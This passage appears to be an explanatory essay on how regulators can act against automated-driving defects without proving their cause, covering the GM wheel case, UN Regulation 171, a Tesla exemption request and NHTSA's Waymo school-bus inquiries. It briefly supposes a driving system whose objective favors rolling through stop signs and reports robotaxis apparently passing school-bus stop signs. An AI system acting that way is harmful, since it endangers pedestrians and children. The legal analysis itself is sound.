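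The government doesn't always have to prove a cause either. In the 1970s, General Motors refused to notify owners of pickup trucks whose wheels were failing, arguing that people had overloaded the trucks with campers. The government had collected 160 owners' statements reporting 436 failures. Leventhal (1975), writing for the appeals court in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, held that a vehicle or part is defective if it fails often enough in everyday use, which includes misuse the maker could have foreseen. For a part meant to last as long as the vehicle, the government can prove a defect without evidence of cause. The maker can rebut this by proving that the failures came from misuse it could not have foreseen.

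By the same reasoning, NHTSA could probably act against a car that keeps running stop signs without establishing whether it fails to detect them or has an objective that favors rolling through them. A maker that blamed inattentive drivers would have to argue that it couldn't have foreseen their inattention, which is hard to do when its software monitors whether they're paying attention.

UN Regulation 171 comes closer to requiring an explanation, because an authority has to approve a driver assistance system before the maker can sell it. The maker has to document how the system works, analyse how faults and limitations could lead to hazards, and show how the design deals with them. After approval, the maker must monitor and report safety-critical events linked to the system. This gives the authority a basis for asking about causes, but the regulation doesn't require the maker to determine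 whether a misread sign or a bad objective caused each violation. The detailed documents also generally stay confidential.

A carmaker seeking an EU exemption from the regulation can use outcomes alone to argue for equivalent safety. Tesla supported Exemption Request 5 without showing how often its cars had misread the speed limit.

NHTSA can still investigate causes. It opened its first school-bus inquiry in October 2025 to examine both how Waymo's system was designed to comply with school-bus laws and whether it could follow them. The new inquiry goes further, aiming in part to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.
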